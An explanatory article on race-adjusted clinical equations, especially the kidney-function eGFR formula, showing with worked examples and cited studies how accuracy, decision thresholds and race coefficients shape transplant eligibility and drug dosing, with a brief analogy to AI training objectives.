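# When predictive accuracy conflicts with the decisions a model's outputs trigger: race-adjusted clinical equations and AI objectives

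## From an estimate to a decision

A clinical prediction equation takes facts about a patient, such as age, sex and the result of a blood test, and returns a number. The number may estimate something a laboratory could measure directly at greater cost, like kidney function, or the probability of an event, like a heart attack in the next ten years. Statisticians usually fit these equations to be accurate, keeping the version whose outputs come closest to the truth in past data. Doctors, hospitals and insurers then apply cut-offs to the outputs to decide, for example, whether a patient joins a transplant list or gets a drug. Many American equations also took the patient's race as an input, generally because it improved the fit, and since about 2019 medical societies have been reconsidering whether to include it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem, since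 they train a model to do well on some measure and then let people act on its outputs.

In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues argue that choosing accuracy as the goal is a value judgment, and one of several that go into even a simple equation. Their example is the formula for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the standard index of kidney function. Its developers chose which patients' data to fit, and most of the original groups contained only Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well the formula worked for anyone else. They also chose to optimise closeness to directly measured kidney function. Someone had to decide how much error was acceptable, how to measure it, and at what values a patient qualifies for a transplant or needs a smaller dose of a drug. The inputs were also a choice,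 and until 2021 they included whether the patient was Black.

Every instrument reflects somebody's choices, such as where to put the marks on a thermometer. The choices matter here because different reasonable choices can lead to different treatment for the same patients. After defining a few terms, we can show this using arithmetic with four kinds of patient.

### Terms

The *target* of a model is the quantity its developers fit it to predict, such as measured kidney function, death within ten years, or next year's medical bill. *Accuracy* is how close the predictions are to the target, and it always needs a measure. A common one is mean squared error, which is the squared difference between each prediction and the true value, averaged over all patients. Squaring makes one miss of ten points count as much as a hundred misses of one point, and patients may not weigh errors that way.

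Two further properties matter for models that output probabilities. *Calibration* means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the outcome. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank people by risk. Its usual measure, the C statistic or AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can have either property without the other. One that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them. Halving every output of a well-calibrated model leaves its ranking unchanged but makes the predicted risks too low.

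A *threshold* is the output value at which the decision changes. A *utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and people use it to weigh one kind of error against another. Yu and colleagues trace the use of utilities in medicine to the decision analysts of the 1950s, who separated how likely an outcome is from how much it matters, which doctors' judgments tend to mix.

Their example is growth hormone. Few doctors would hesitate to prescribe it to an eight-year-old whose height is falling below the third percentile and who has a mutation that disables the hormone's gene. A fourteen-year-old at the tenth percentile, with no known cause for his short stature, is a much harder case. Experts disagree about what hormone level counts as a deficiency, but at least as much of the controversy arises because the people involved want different things. The boy may think even a chance of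 two extra centimetres is worth two years of daily injections. His doctor may give more weight to the rare side effects, and his insurer may have a third view.

Analysts can put numbers on preferences like these. In a method called the standard gamble, they ask a person to choose between living some years in a lesser state of health for certain and taking a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability *q* or death with probability 1 − *q*. They vary *q* until the person has no preference. If that happens when *q* is 0.9, the lesser state has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. The answers depend on how the analyst frames the question, and Yu and colleagues see no clean way to combine the answers of people who want different things. Still, a rough number stated openly has an advantage over one left implicit in a cut-off, because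 everyone can inspect it.

### Where a threshold comes from

Suppose a doctor must either treat a patient or not, and the patient has the disease with probability *p*. Let *B*, the benefit of needed treatment, be the difference that treatment makes to the utility of someone who has the disease. Let *H*, the harm of needless treatment, be the utility that someone without the disease loses by having it. Treating then gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is worth doing when

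*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, and so the rule is to treat when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a needless course of treatment loses 1 unit of utility and a needed course gains 9, the threshold for treating is 1/10, or 10%. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% risk, treating everyone gives 10 people a gain of 9 and 90 people a loss of 1, so the total gains equal the total losses. Above 10%, treatment produces a net gain.

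The formula can also be used to work out the trade-off that a threshold implies. A committee that sets a threshold of 10% has implicitly accepted nine needless treatments for each needed one. A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. A threshold of 65% fits a treatment that is hard on people who did not need it, with *H* at 13 and *B* at 7. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, later led a paper proposing labels to disclose such priorities in clinical AI tools, some of which may favour saving money and others aggressive treatment.

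The prediction model supplies only *p*. Better data can improve *p* but can't settle what *H* and *B* should be, so two people who agree on the risk may still want different thresholds, as the boy and his insurer might. The rule is also a simplification, because it assumes that the probability is calibrated, that *H* and *B* are the same for every patient, and that treating one person takes nothing from another. The last assumption fails for donor kidneys. When the output is a quantity such as eGFR, the threshold is a level of organ function, which makes the weighing of harms even harder to see. But any cut-off still involves a trade-off between making some patients wait too long and treating others too early.

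### Two models and four kinds of patient

A hypothetical population has four equally common types of patient, whose true risks of a disease are 4%, 14%, 60% and 80%. Model A gives the 4% and 14% patients the same estimate, their average of 9%, and gives the other patients their true risks. Model B gives the two low-risk types their true risks but gives the 60% and 80% patients the same estimate, their average of 70%.

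| True risk | Model A | Model B | Best decision, 10% threshold | Best decision, 65% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 4% | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 14% | 9% | 14% | Treat | Do not treat |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | Treat | Do not treat |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | Treat | Treat |

By the usual standards, A is the better model. Its estimates are off by 5 percentage points for half the patients, giving a mean squared error of 0.00125 against true risk. B's are off by 10 points for the other half, giving an error of 0.005, four times as large. In practice, we can observe only who falls ill, not true risk, but scoring against actual illness adds the same unavoidable error to both models (about 0.14) and leaves their order unchanged. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 9% of patients given a 9% risk fall ill, as do 70% of those given a 70% risk. A also discriminates slightly better, with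 a C statistic of 0.845 to B's 0.832, counting ties as half.

At the 10% threshold, model B is the better one to use, even though it is less accurate. A doctor who follows model A leaves the 14% patients untreated, because its estimate for them is 9%. For every 100 of these patients, treatment would have given 14 people a gain of 9 units each and 86 people a loss of 1 unit each, a net gain of 40 units. A doctor who follows model B treats them and makes the best available decision for all four types of patient.

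At a threshold of 65% the ranking reverses. Model B gives patients with a true risk of 60% an output of 70%, so they are treated. With *H* at 13 and *B* at 7, this does a net harm of 100 units for every 100 of them. Model A leads to the right decision for every patient. Model B leads to better decisions at any threshold between 4% and 14%, and Model A does at any threshold between 60% and 80%. At all other thresholds, the two models lead to the same decisions.

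This happens because mean squared error counts errors at every level of risk, while a decision depends only on whether a patient's estimated risk is above the treatment threshold. A's advantage in accuracy comes entirely from the 60% and 80% patients, and a doctor using a 10% threshold would treat all of them under either model.

The example is contrived, and accuracy still matters. A model that separated all four types would do at least as well as both A and B at every threshold. The conflict arises between models that each lose some information, because their decisions depend on which information they lose. All real equations lose some, since they use a few inputs to describe many different patients. An input such as race matters because it changes which patients an equation groups together.

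### How race entered the equations

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces race adjustment to the spirometer, a nineteenth-century device that measures how much air a person can breathe out. Samuel Cartwright, an American plantation physician, used one to compare enslaved Black people with free White people, found about 20% lower lung function in the Black group, and presented the gap as proof that Black people were fit for enslavement. The mathematician Kelly Miller attacked this reasoning, to little effect. A 1974 study of Black and White asbestos workers reported a 13% difference in lung function without properly accounting for social and environmental conditions, and versions of that figure went into spirometer software around the world.

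Most later equations came to include race through a more routine process, which Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Researchers collected records of patients and outcomes, then used regression to find which characteristics were associated with the outcome. Race often was, because minority patients in the United States routinely have different health outcomes from White patients, so the researchers kept it in. Vyas and colleagues call this "a defensible empirical logic", and it is hard to fault if the goal is accuracy. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, whose calculator estimates the risks of heart surgery, acknowledged that race had an association with outcomes, "although we do not know the underlying mechanism".

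The three physicians think a correlation is not enough to justify using race in a predictive tool, and that the decision should depend on how race affects the outcome. Different coefficients might be justified if the gaps came from genes, but there is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them, and many of the gaps more likely come from the effects of racism on health. An equation that includes such a gap can make an injustice look like a biological fact. Racial categories are also crude, and doctors have no guideline for whether to adjust the result of a patient with a White mother and a Black father. Vyas and colleagues want developers to ask whether the evidence for a correction is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. A correction based on robust evidence can still worsen those inequities,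 much as model A has the lower error but does worse at the 10% threshold.

Their evidence of actual harm is weaker than their account of how race came to be included. They list thirteen tools, and for most of them they infer the harm from the direction of the adjustment. For instance, a score for kidney stones adds 3 points out of 13 for patients who are not Black, which "may" steer doctors away from a thorough work-up of Black patients. When other researchers tested that score on new patients, race did not predict stones. The adjustments also differ in direction. A heart-failure score from the American Heart Association rates Black patients as lower risk, which could make them less likely to get specialist attention. The surgeons' calculator rates them as higher risk (0.586% against 0.492% for the death of an otherwise low-risk bypass patient), which could make them less likely to get the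 operation. Whether a higher number helps or hurts patients depends on what doctors do on each side of the threshold, which the equation does not show.

One argument for keeping race is also based on the interests of minority patients. The 2023 article *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes some developers' fear that leaving race out will reduce accuracy for everyone and hurt minority groups in particular. Horsfall and colleagues report that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed the literature and concluded in 2024 that the benefits and risks of removal depend heavily on the clinical context. This seems right, since the four-type example suggests that the effect of dropping an input depends on the threshold and on which patients are near it.

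The fullest count of the tools at issue comes from Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues (2025), in *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity*, who searched websites and published articles and found 48 calculators that use race or ethnicity. Of these, 42 predict a risk, five set the normal range for a laboratory test and one recommends a therapy. Developers had already revised seven to leave race and ethnicity out:

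- anaemia in pregnancy
- the risk of cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries
- kidney function, in an older equation known as MDRD
- the quality of donor kidneys
- normal lung function
- vaginal birth after a caesarean
- urinary tract infection in small children

Seven of 48 probably understates the change, because kidney and lung function tests are among the most common in medicine. But the change for individual patients may be smaller than it sounds. Visweswaran and colleagues point out that a new equation alters everyone's result but is likely to change the clinical decision for only a small subset of people.

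*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 medical societies had removed race from their equations for lung function, kidney function, vaginal birth after a caesarean, and the cardiovascular risk that guides treatment of high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons had refused to remove it from its surgical calculator, as had the International Osteoporosis Foundation from a tool that predicts fractures. Both argued that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. In November, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief by the health policy research group KFF, reported that a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools.

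A specialty society's recommendation does not by itself change the software in a hospital laboratory. The California Health Care Foundation says older tools persist because responsibility is divided among clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers. Even the kidney equation, which has had a race-free replacement since 2021, is affected. McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the new version unevenly.

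## The kidney function equation and its race coefficient

Kidney function gives the best data on race adjustment, because researchers can check the estimate against a direct measurement. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Staff obtain the measured GFR (mGFR) by giving the patient a substance that the kidneys clear, such as iothalamate, and tracking how fast it leaves the blood. Hospitals seldom do this because it is complicated and expensive (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*).

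Doctors usually rely on creatinine instead, a waste product that muscle releases and the kidneys remove. When the kidneys filter more slowly, creatinine builds up in the blood. But a muscular person also tends to have more of it, so two people with the same level can have different filtration rates. The eGFR equations estimate GFR from the creatinine level, using age and sex as rough stand-ins for influences such as muscle mass.

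### Where the coefficient came from

In 1999, researchers published a kidney function equation based on the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) trial. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that they fitted it to 1,628 patients, only 187 of them Black. Study staff assigned race themselves, without explicit criteria and probably by skin colour. On average, Black patients had a higher measured glomerular filtration rate (mGFR) than other patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so one version of the equation multiplied their estimates by 1.18. The increase was 21.2% in the version that came into common use, as *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) equations in Black adults* reports, and 15.9% in the equation that followed it.

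That later equation came out in 2009. A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. The group used least squares, which means choosing the coefficients with the lowest mean squared error, and it worked with the logarithm of GFR. A constant added on a logarithmic scale becomes a multiplier on the ordinary scale, which is why race enters as a percentage. For a man with a creatinine level *S* above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation is

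eGFR = 141 × (*S*/0.9)<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.9929<sup>age</sup>, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black.

A made-up example shows why the last term reduces error. Suppose that at some creatinine level mGFR averages 50 in non-Black participants and 58 in Black participants. An equation without race has to give both groups the same estimate. With CKD-EPI's mix of participants, least squares would put that estimate at about 52.4, which is 2.4 too high for non-Black participants and 5.6 too low for Black participants. An equation with the race term can estimate 50 for non-Black participants and multiply that by 1.16 to get 58 for Black participants, which removes both average errors.

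Nobody has fully explained the difference that the race coefficient corrects for. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but Arjun Manrai, who studies biomedical data at Harvard Medical School, thinks the evidence does not support this, the school reports. Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues tested a range of explanations in 1,248 people with kidney disease. Adjusting for body composition and related factors shrank the gap by only about a third, according to *Time for some new Equations*, from the kidney doctors' journal club NephJC.

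The coefficient also works poorly outside the United States, where it made estimates worse in several studies cited by NephJC. About 70% of the African Americans in the underlying data came from a single study, and most of that study's participants already had kidney disease.

### A patient near the transplant threshold

Without the race term, the 2009 equation gives a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level just under 3.5 mg/dL an eGFR of 18. American patients become eligible for the kidney transplant list when their GFR falls below 20, so he qualifies. If his record lists him as Black, the laboratory multiplies 18 by 1.159 and reports 20.9, so he does not qualify until the unmultiplied figure drops below about 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159).

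Whether this is a mistake depends on his true filtration rate. If it is 21, the adjusted estimate is almost exactly right and he is not yet eligible. If it is 18, he is eligible, but the coefficient has kept him off the list.

The usual measure of accuracy for these equations is P30, the percentage of people whose eGFR is within 30% of their mGFR. For someone with an mGFR of 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 counts as accurate, so the two estimates, 18 and 20.9, score the same. P30 also doesn't measure the direction of errors. An equation that returned 1.25 times everyone's true value would have a P30 of 100%, but nobody would reach the transplant list until their true GFR had fallen below 16. Specialists consider a P30 of 80% to 90% acceptable for many purposes and prefer 90% or more.

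NephJC concludes that it is foolish to base decisions on hard cut-offs, such as stopping the diabetes drug metformin at an estimated GFR of 30 or listing patients for transplant at 20. An estimate of 33 is within 30% of the true value if that value is anywhere from about 25 to 47, and 10% to 15% of patients have estimates that are further off than that. This is a good reason to measure GFR directly when a patient is close to a cut-off. Cut-offs are still needed, because there are too few donor kidneys for everyone and someone has to decide who may start waiting.

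### Keep, drop or refit

By 2021, some hospitals had stopped using the coefficient and were reporting the non-Black value for everyone. That year, the CKD-EPI group compared this approach with keeping the coefficient and with refitting the equation, which meant re-estimating every coefficient from the 2009 data without a race term. The group tested the three approaches on a separate set of 12 studies with 4,050 participants, 579 of them Black. It also tested equations that use cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter from the blood, whose level depends less on muscle.

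In the table below, a positive error means the estimate was too high. "Right stage" is the percentage of people whose eGFR and mGFR fell in the same stage of kidney function, such as 30 to 44 or 45 to 59.

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, non-Black | P30, Black | P30, non-Black | Right stage, Black | Right stage, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, coefficient kept | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% | 63.2% | 68.5% |
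| Creatinine, coefficient dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% | 59.2% | 68.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| Cystatin C alone, no race term | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Both markers, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

For Black participants, the choice between keeping and dropping the coefficient depends on the measure of accuracy. Dropping it nearly doubled the size of the median error and put fewer people in the right stage, but P30 rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

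Compared with simply dropping the coefficient, refitting the equation without it halves the error for Black participants and moves the other half to everyone else. The difference between the two groups' median errors is 7.6 either way, against 3.2 with the coefficient kept. When the CKD-EPI group varied the weight of Black participants in the data from 0% to 100%, the error for each group changed but the difference between them did not. Black people made up 31.5% of the data, more than twice their share of American adults, so the refitted equation is more accurate for them and less accurate for others than it would be with a representative sample. This split resulted from which studies the group had pooled by 2009, rather than from a deliberate choice.

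Adding cystatin C improved the estimates more than any way of handling race in a creatinine equation. When the equation used both creatinine and cystatin C, P30 was above 90% in both groups and the difference in median error fell to 3.0. Hsu and colleagues likewise found that race added nothing to an equation based on cystatin C. However, a cystatin C test costs more than a creatinine test.

The exact errors in the table may not carry over to other patients. Yan and colleagues pooled results from several studies and found that creatinine equations gave estimates for Black participants that ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low, depending on the equation and the group studied. Equations using cystatin C alone had an average error of half a point or less in both racial groups.

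### Accuracy close to the cut-off

The 2021 test set is also a poor guide to what happens at the transplant threshold, because its Black participants had an average mGFR of 84 and only 14 of them were below 30.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied a more relevant group, 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease, some of whom had their GFR measured directly (mGFR). Among those with an mGFR from 15 to just under 20, all of whom should have qualified for a transplant, the average measured value was 17.9. The 2009 equation gave them an average of 19.6 without the coefficient and 22.7 with it, which is above the transplant cutoff of 20. For patients with an mGFR of 40 to 45, the average estimate was almost exactly right with the coefficient and 5.9 too low without it.

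The evidence near the threshold comes from only 20 people, and some of the pattern would appear with any imperfect estimate, because people selected for a very low result on one test tend to get a somewhat higher result on another. The cystatin C equation, which has no race term, also overestimated kidney function in these patients, by 6.9. Still, the estimate without the coefficient was the closest of the three for these 20 people, whose treatment depends on a cut-off of 20.

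Zelnick and colleagues also followed 1,616 patients to see when their eGFR first fell below 20. With the coefficient, 462 reached that point during the study. Without it, another 127 would have, and the median time would have been 12.0 years instead of 13.9. A national policy now requires transplant centres to restore waiting time that Black patients lost because of the coefficient.

### Why the task force chose the refitted equation

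The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the question in July 2020. At least four of its members also worked on the refitted equation. Over ten months it considered 26 ways of estimating GFR, and *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six attributes on which it compared them:

- whether laboratories had a standardised test available
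- how hard the approach would be to put in place
- the diversity of the people whose data went into the equation
- performance against mGFR
- consequences for patient care, research and the tracking of disease in the population
- how well it centred on patients

The task force recommended that every American laboratory switch immediately to the refitted creatinine equation. It reasoned that the equation left out race, was developed with data from a diverse set of participants, needed no new blood test and was accurate enough. It also judged that the equation's consequences would not fall disproportionately on any one group, whereas dropping the coefficient without refitting the equation would have put all of the added error on Black patients. The task force also called for much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm a diagnosis.

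Accuracy was thus one of six considerations. Judged only by closeness to mGFR, the new creatinine equation is slightly worse than the old one. The typical error for Black patients is about the same size as before but in the opposite direction, and for everyone else it has grown from 0.5 to 3.9. Someone who thinks an estimate should be as close as possible to the truth has grounds to object to the new equation, but there are grounds to approve of it if missing kidney disease in Black patients is worse than diagnosing it too readily.

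### One number, many decisions

The direction of the error matters because doctors use eGFR for many purposes. A lower eGFR can lead to an earlier diagnosis, a referral to a specialist and a place on the transplant list. It can also rule out metformin, reduce the dose of a chemotherapy drug, or disqualify someone from donating a kidney or joining a clinical trial.

Diao, Manrai and colleagues estimated the size of these effects in *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021). They took 9,522 Black adults from a national health survey and recalculated each person's eGFR without the coefficient. The proportion with chronic kidney disease rose from 14.9% to 18.4%, equivalent to nearly a million new diagnoses nationwide. Of those who already had the disease, 29.1% moved to a more severe stage, according to an NHS summary of the paper. Harvard Medical School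 gives the consequences for treatment:

- up to 14,000 more Black patients would qualify for a transplant
- up to 560,000 more Black adults would become ineligible to donate a kidney
- the number of Black adults who might no longer qualify for metformin would rise by 28%
- the number advised to take a lower dose of ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, would rise by 54%

Comparing the 560,000 potential donors with the 14,000 people who already have advanced disease would be misleading, because very few of those donors would ever have offered a kidney. But living donors are often relatives, so a shortage of Black donors could undo some of the gain for Black patients who need a transplant. The drug figures are also rough upper limits. Manrai expects that many doctors would leave patients on a medicine they tolerate well and monitor them more closely.

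These figures assume that laboratories drop the coefficient without refitting the equation. The refitted equation changes Black patients' results by about half as much. The 60-year-old man's estimate falls from 20.9 to 19.4 instead of 18, which is still low enough to make him eligible for a transplant. The refitted equation also changes everyone else's results. A non-Black man of the same age whose old estimate was 19 now gets 20.4, so he has to wait longer to qualify.

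Diao's group repeated the analysis for the refitted equation in 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* reports that about 222,000 Black adults might need lower doses or have to avoid certain drugs, and 1.47 million non-Black adults might no longer need a dose adjustment. The study's abstract, reprinted by Physician's Weekly (2022), states that the racial and ethnic mix of the people whose data are used to develop an equation substantially affects whose care changes.

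The effect of removing the race coefficient can be small in a given clinic. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* compared the 2009 and 2021 equations for Black patients at one diabetes centre. Kidney function ruled out metformin for 8.02% of them under the old equation and 8.36% under the new one.

No single shift in eGFR can help a group of patients with all of these decisions. In principle, a health system could keep the estimate as accurate as possible and adjust each threshold according to which mistake is worse for that decision. A transplant programme might accept patients a little early, and an oncologist might stay cautious with a toxic drug. But changing the equation was much easier, because the thresholds are spread across drug labels, insurance rules and national transplant policy, and no one body controls them all.

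### The case for keeping race

Two of the people behind the race-free equation had earlier warned against removing the coefficient. In 2020, Andrew Levey, who led the work on the 2009 equation, and Neil Powe, who sat on the task force, wrote with three colleagues that leaving race out would systematically underestimate Black patients' GFR. They preferred to tell patients how the equation used race, let them decline to state their race, and confirm doubtful results with cystatin C. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a history of the measure, summarises these proposals. The 2021 test results confirmed their warning about simply dropping the coefficient.

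Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation was already fair in the way that matters, because Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR got the same treatment recommendations. That is true on average in the data used to fit the equation, but only roughly true in the 2021 test data, where the old equation overestimated GFR by 3.2 mL/min/1.73 m² more in Black participants than in non-Black participants. Williams also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults will lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease under the new equation. CKD-EPI's projection, from older survey data, was about 3 million. Some of these people will be better off without the diagnosis, and some will miss treatment they need.

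### Filtration or kidney failure

So far the target has been mGFR, but patients care about filtration mainly because of what losing it can lead to. In *Association of Estimated GFR Calculated Using Race-Free Equations With Kidney Failure* (2022), Gutiérrez, Sang and colleagues studied who later needed dialysis or a transplant. They combined data from eight American studies of 62,011 adults, about a third of them Black, who were followed for an average of 13 years. Over that time, 8% of the Black participants and 4% of the others developed kidney failure.

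The researchers then compared people with the same eGFR. At an eGFR of 60 by the old equation, Black participants developed kidney failure at 2.8 times the rate of non-Black participants of the same age and sex. With the race-free creatinine equation, the ratio was 1.3, and the confidence interval (0.8 to 2.1) included equal rates. With cystatin C, alone or combined with creatinine, the ratio was about 3.

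The trade publication AJMC, in *Dual-Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment, New Data Find*, took this to mean that the race-free equation may underestimate Black adults' risk of kidney failure and delay their care. That doesn't follow, and it isn't in the paper's abstract. For the same blood test result, the new equation gives a Black patient a lower eGFR than the old one, which makes the patient look sicker and puts them closer to the threshold for referral. *Prediction of cardiovascular events and all-cause mortality using race and race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate in African Americans* compared five equations in 5,129 Black adults in Mississippi, and the race-free creatinine equation gave the lowest estimates. The only patients the switch could make look healthier are non-Black patients.

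The ratio fell because the new equation changes who has an eGFR of 60. On average, the Black participants at that value now have healthier kidneys than those the old equation put there, and the non-Black participants have less healthy ones. This hides part of the difference in risk between the groups, which is a problem for anyone who uses eGFR to study racial disparities. Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest using the equation with both markers for that purpose.

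The race-free creatinine equation could be an improvement for a doctor who wants an eGFR of 60 to mean roughly the same chance of kidney failure for every patient, because it comes closest to meeting that standard. But it is among the worst equations if an eGFR of 60 should mean the same filtration rate for every patient. No equation can meet both standards as long as Black patients are more likely to develop kidney failure at the same filtration rate.

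### Drug doses

Pharmacists have mostly used a different formula. National Kidney Foundation guidance notes that an equation called Cockcroft-Gault has informed most dosing decisions for drugs that the kidneys remove since 1976. It estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

The Cockcroft-Gault equation was developed from data on 249 veterans and has no term for race. On June 1, 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of American pharmacy organisations called for the 2021 equation to replace it in decisions about medication. Because Cockcroft-Gault was already race-free, the change would not remove a race term, although the announcement describes it as a move to "race-free" eGFR. The stronger reasons for the change are accuracy and consistency. Some pharmacists replace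 a low creatinine result with a higher one before using Cockcroft-Gault, and the rules for doing so vary widely. The consensus statement behind the call, *U.S. Pharmacy Organizations Endorse Transition from Cockcroft-Gault Estimated Creatinine Clearance* (2026), says that clear evidence refutes the practice. Drug companies also increasingly use eGFR in their own studies, so more of the dosing advice for new drugs refers to it.

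The coalition wants doses to account for the patient's body surface area. A standard eGFR is scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 square metres, but how fast a drug leaves the body depends on the patient's actual filtration rate. A large man with a surface area of 2.1 square metres and a reported eGFR of 50 filters about 61 mL a minute, so a dose based on 50 could be too low.

Many older drug labels still base doses on Cockcroft-Gault. University of Minnesota's *Shifting Paradigms in Kidney Function Assessment for Medication Dosing* (2026) advises pharmacists to use their judgment when the two methods give different doses, and to check drug levels in the blood where necessary. The risk is greatest with chemotherapy drugs whose effective dose is close to the toxic one. For these drugs, *Narrow Therapeutic Index Chemotherapy Dosing With eGFR* (McGovern, 2026) reports that a panel of specialists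 recommends comparing results from different equations, settling the dose with the rest of the care team, and watching for patients whose estimates are especially likely to be wrong.

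## Restoring lost time on the kidney transplant waiting list

A doctor who doubts an eGFR can repeat the test or ignore a small change. The American kidney transplant waiting list works more mechanically. A patient's priority depends largely on how long they have waited, and the clock can start when their GFR reaches 20. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, a briefing for the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the list, explains how this works for adults. A transplant programme can register a patient at any time, but waiting time begins on the earliest of these dates:

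- the day of registration, if the patient's GFR is already 20 or below
- the day their GFR falls to 20 or below, if that comes after registration
- the day they started regular dialysis, even if that was before registration

Kidney function often declines slowly, so a small upward shift in the estimate can greatly delay the start of a patient's waiting time. Suppose a Black man's eGFR, calculated without the race coefficient, falls by 2 points a year. He reaches 20 about 16 months before he reaches 17.3, the level he needed under the 2009 equation. If he loses only 1 point a year, the delay is nearly three years. If his kidneys fail during the delay, his waiting time starts with dialysis, and he loses the chance of a transplant that would have spared him dialysis. The wait for a kidney averages three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a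 race-based kidney test helps Black* (2026), and can be far longer in some parts of the country.

The choice among race-free equations matters too. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) describes a study of how much waiting time patients can build up before their kidneys fail. With the equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, Black patients averaged 21 months and White patients 26. The difference could be due to chance, but it was larger than with the race-free creatinine equation. Ku, one of the researchers, thinks the creatinine equation may do the most to reduce racial differences in this early waiting time, though she wants confirmation from other groups of patients. The combined equation comes closest to measured GFR, but if Ku is right, the creatinine equation gives Black and White patients the most equal time on the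 list.

### The ban and the backdating rule

On July 27, 2022, the OPTN banned formulas with a race variable from every use its policies cover, including deciding when waiting time starts. The ban covered calculations from that date on, and a transition plan allowed recalculated eGFR values and changes to waiting time for certain Black candidates, according to *Implementation notice* (2022) from UNOS, the contractor that runs the network. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023) reports that the board approved a broader remedy on December 5, 2022, which took effect on January 5, 2023. Every kidney programme had until January 3, 2024 to review its list, request credit for the Black candidates who qualified, tell all its candidates about the process, and confirm to the network that it had finished. The OPTN's committees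 had first proposed a voluntary review, but they made it compulsory after public comments requested this more often than any other change.

To get credit for a candidate, a programme needs a dated laboratory result that gives an eGFR above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or below without it. In Poff's example, a patient whose eGFR drops from 22 to 19 when the coefficient is removed qualifies, but one whose eGFR drops from 14 to 11 doesn't, because 14 was already below the threshold.

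The programme can use any race-free formula, and the choice affects how much waiting time the patient gets. Large laboratories used to print a Black and a non-Black value on each report. The network accepts the non-Black value, which is the old equation's result without the race coefficient, as proof. A programme can also recalculate the result with the refitted 2021 equation, which gives Black patients somewhat higher estimates than this. For a 60-year-old man whose reported eGFR was falling by 2 points a year, the printed value would start his waiting time nine or ten months earlier than the 2021 equation would. The committees considered requiring the 2021 equation but decided to match the ban, which also leaves the choice of formula open.

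Black patients can also receive credit for time before they joined the list, which the ordinary rule allows only for time on dialysis. For example, a White patient whose eGFR fell to 19 in 2018 but whose doctor didn't refer him for a transplant until 2020 starts accruing waiting time in 2020, when a programme registers him. A Black patient registered on the same day, whose 2018 result was 22 with the coefficient and 19 without it, can now count his waiting time from 2018.

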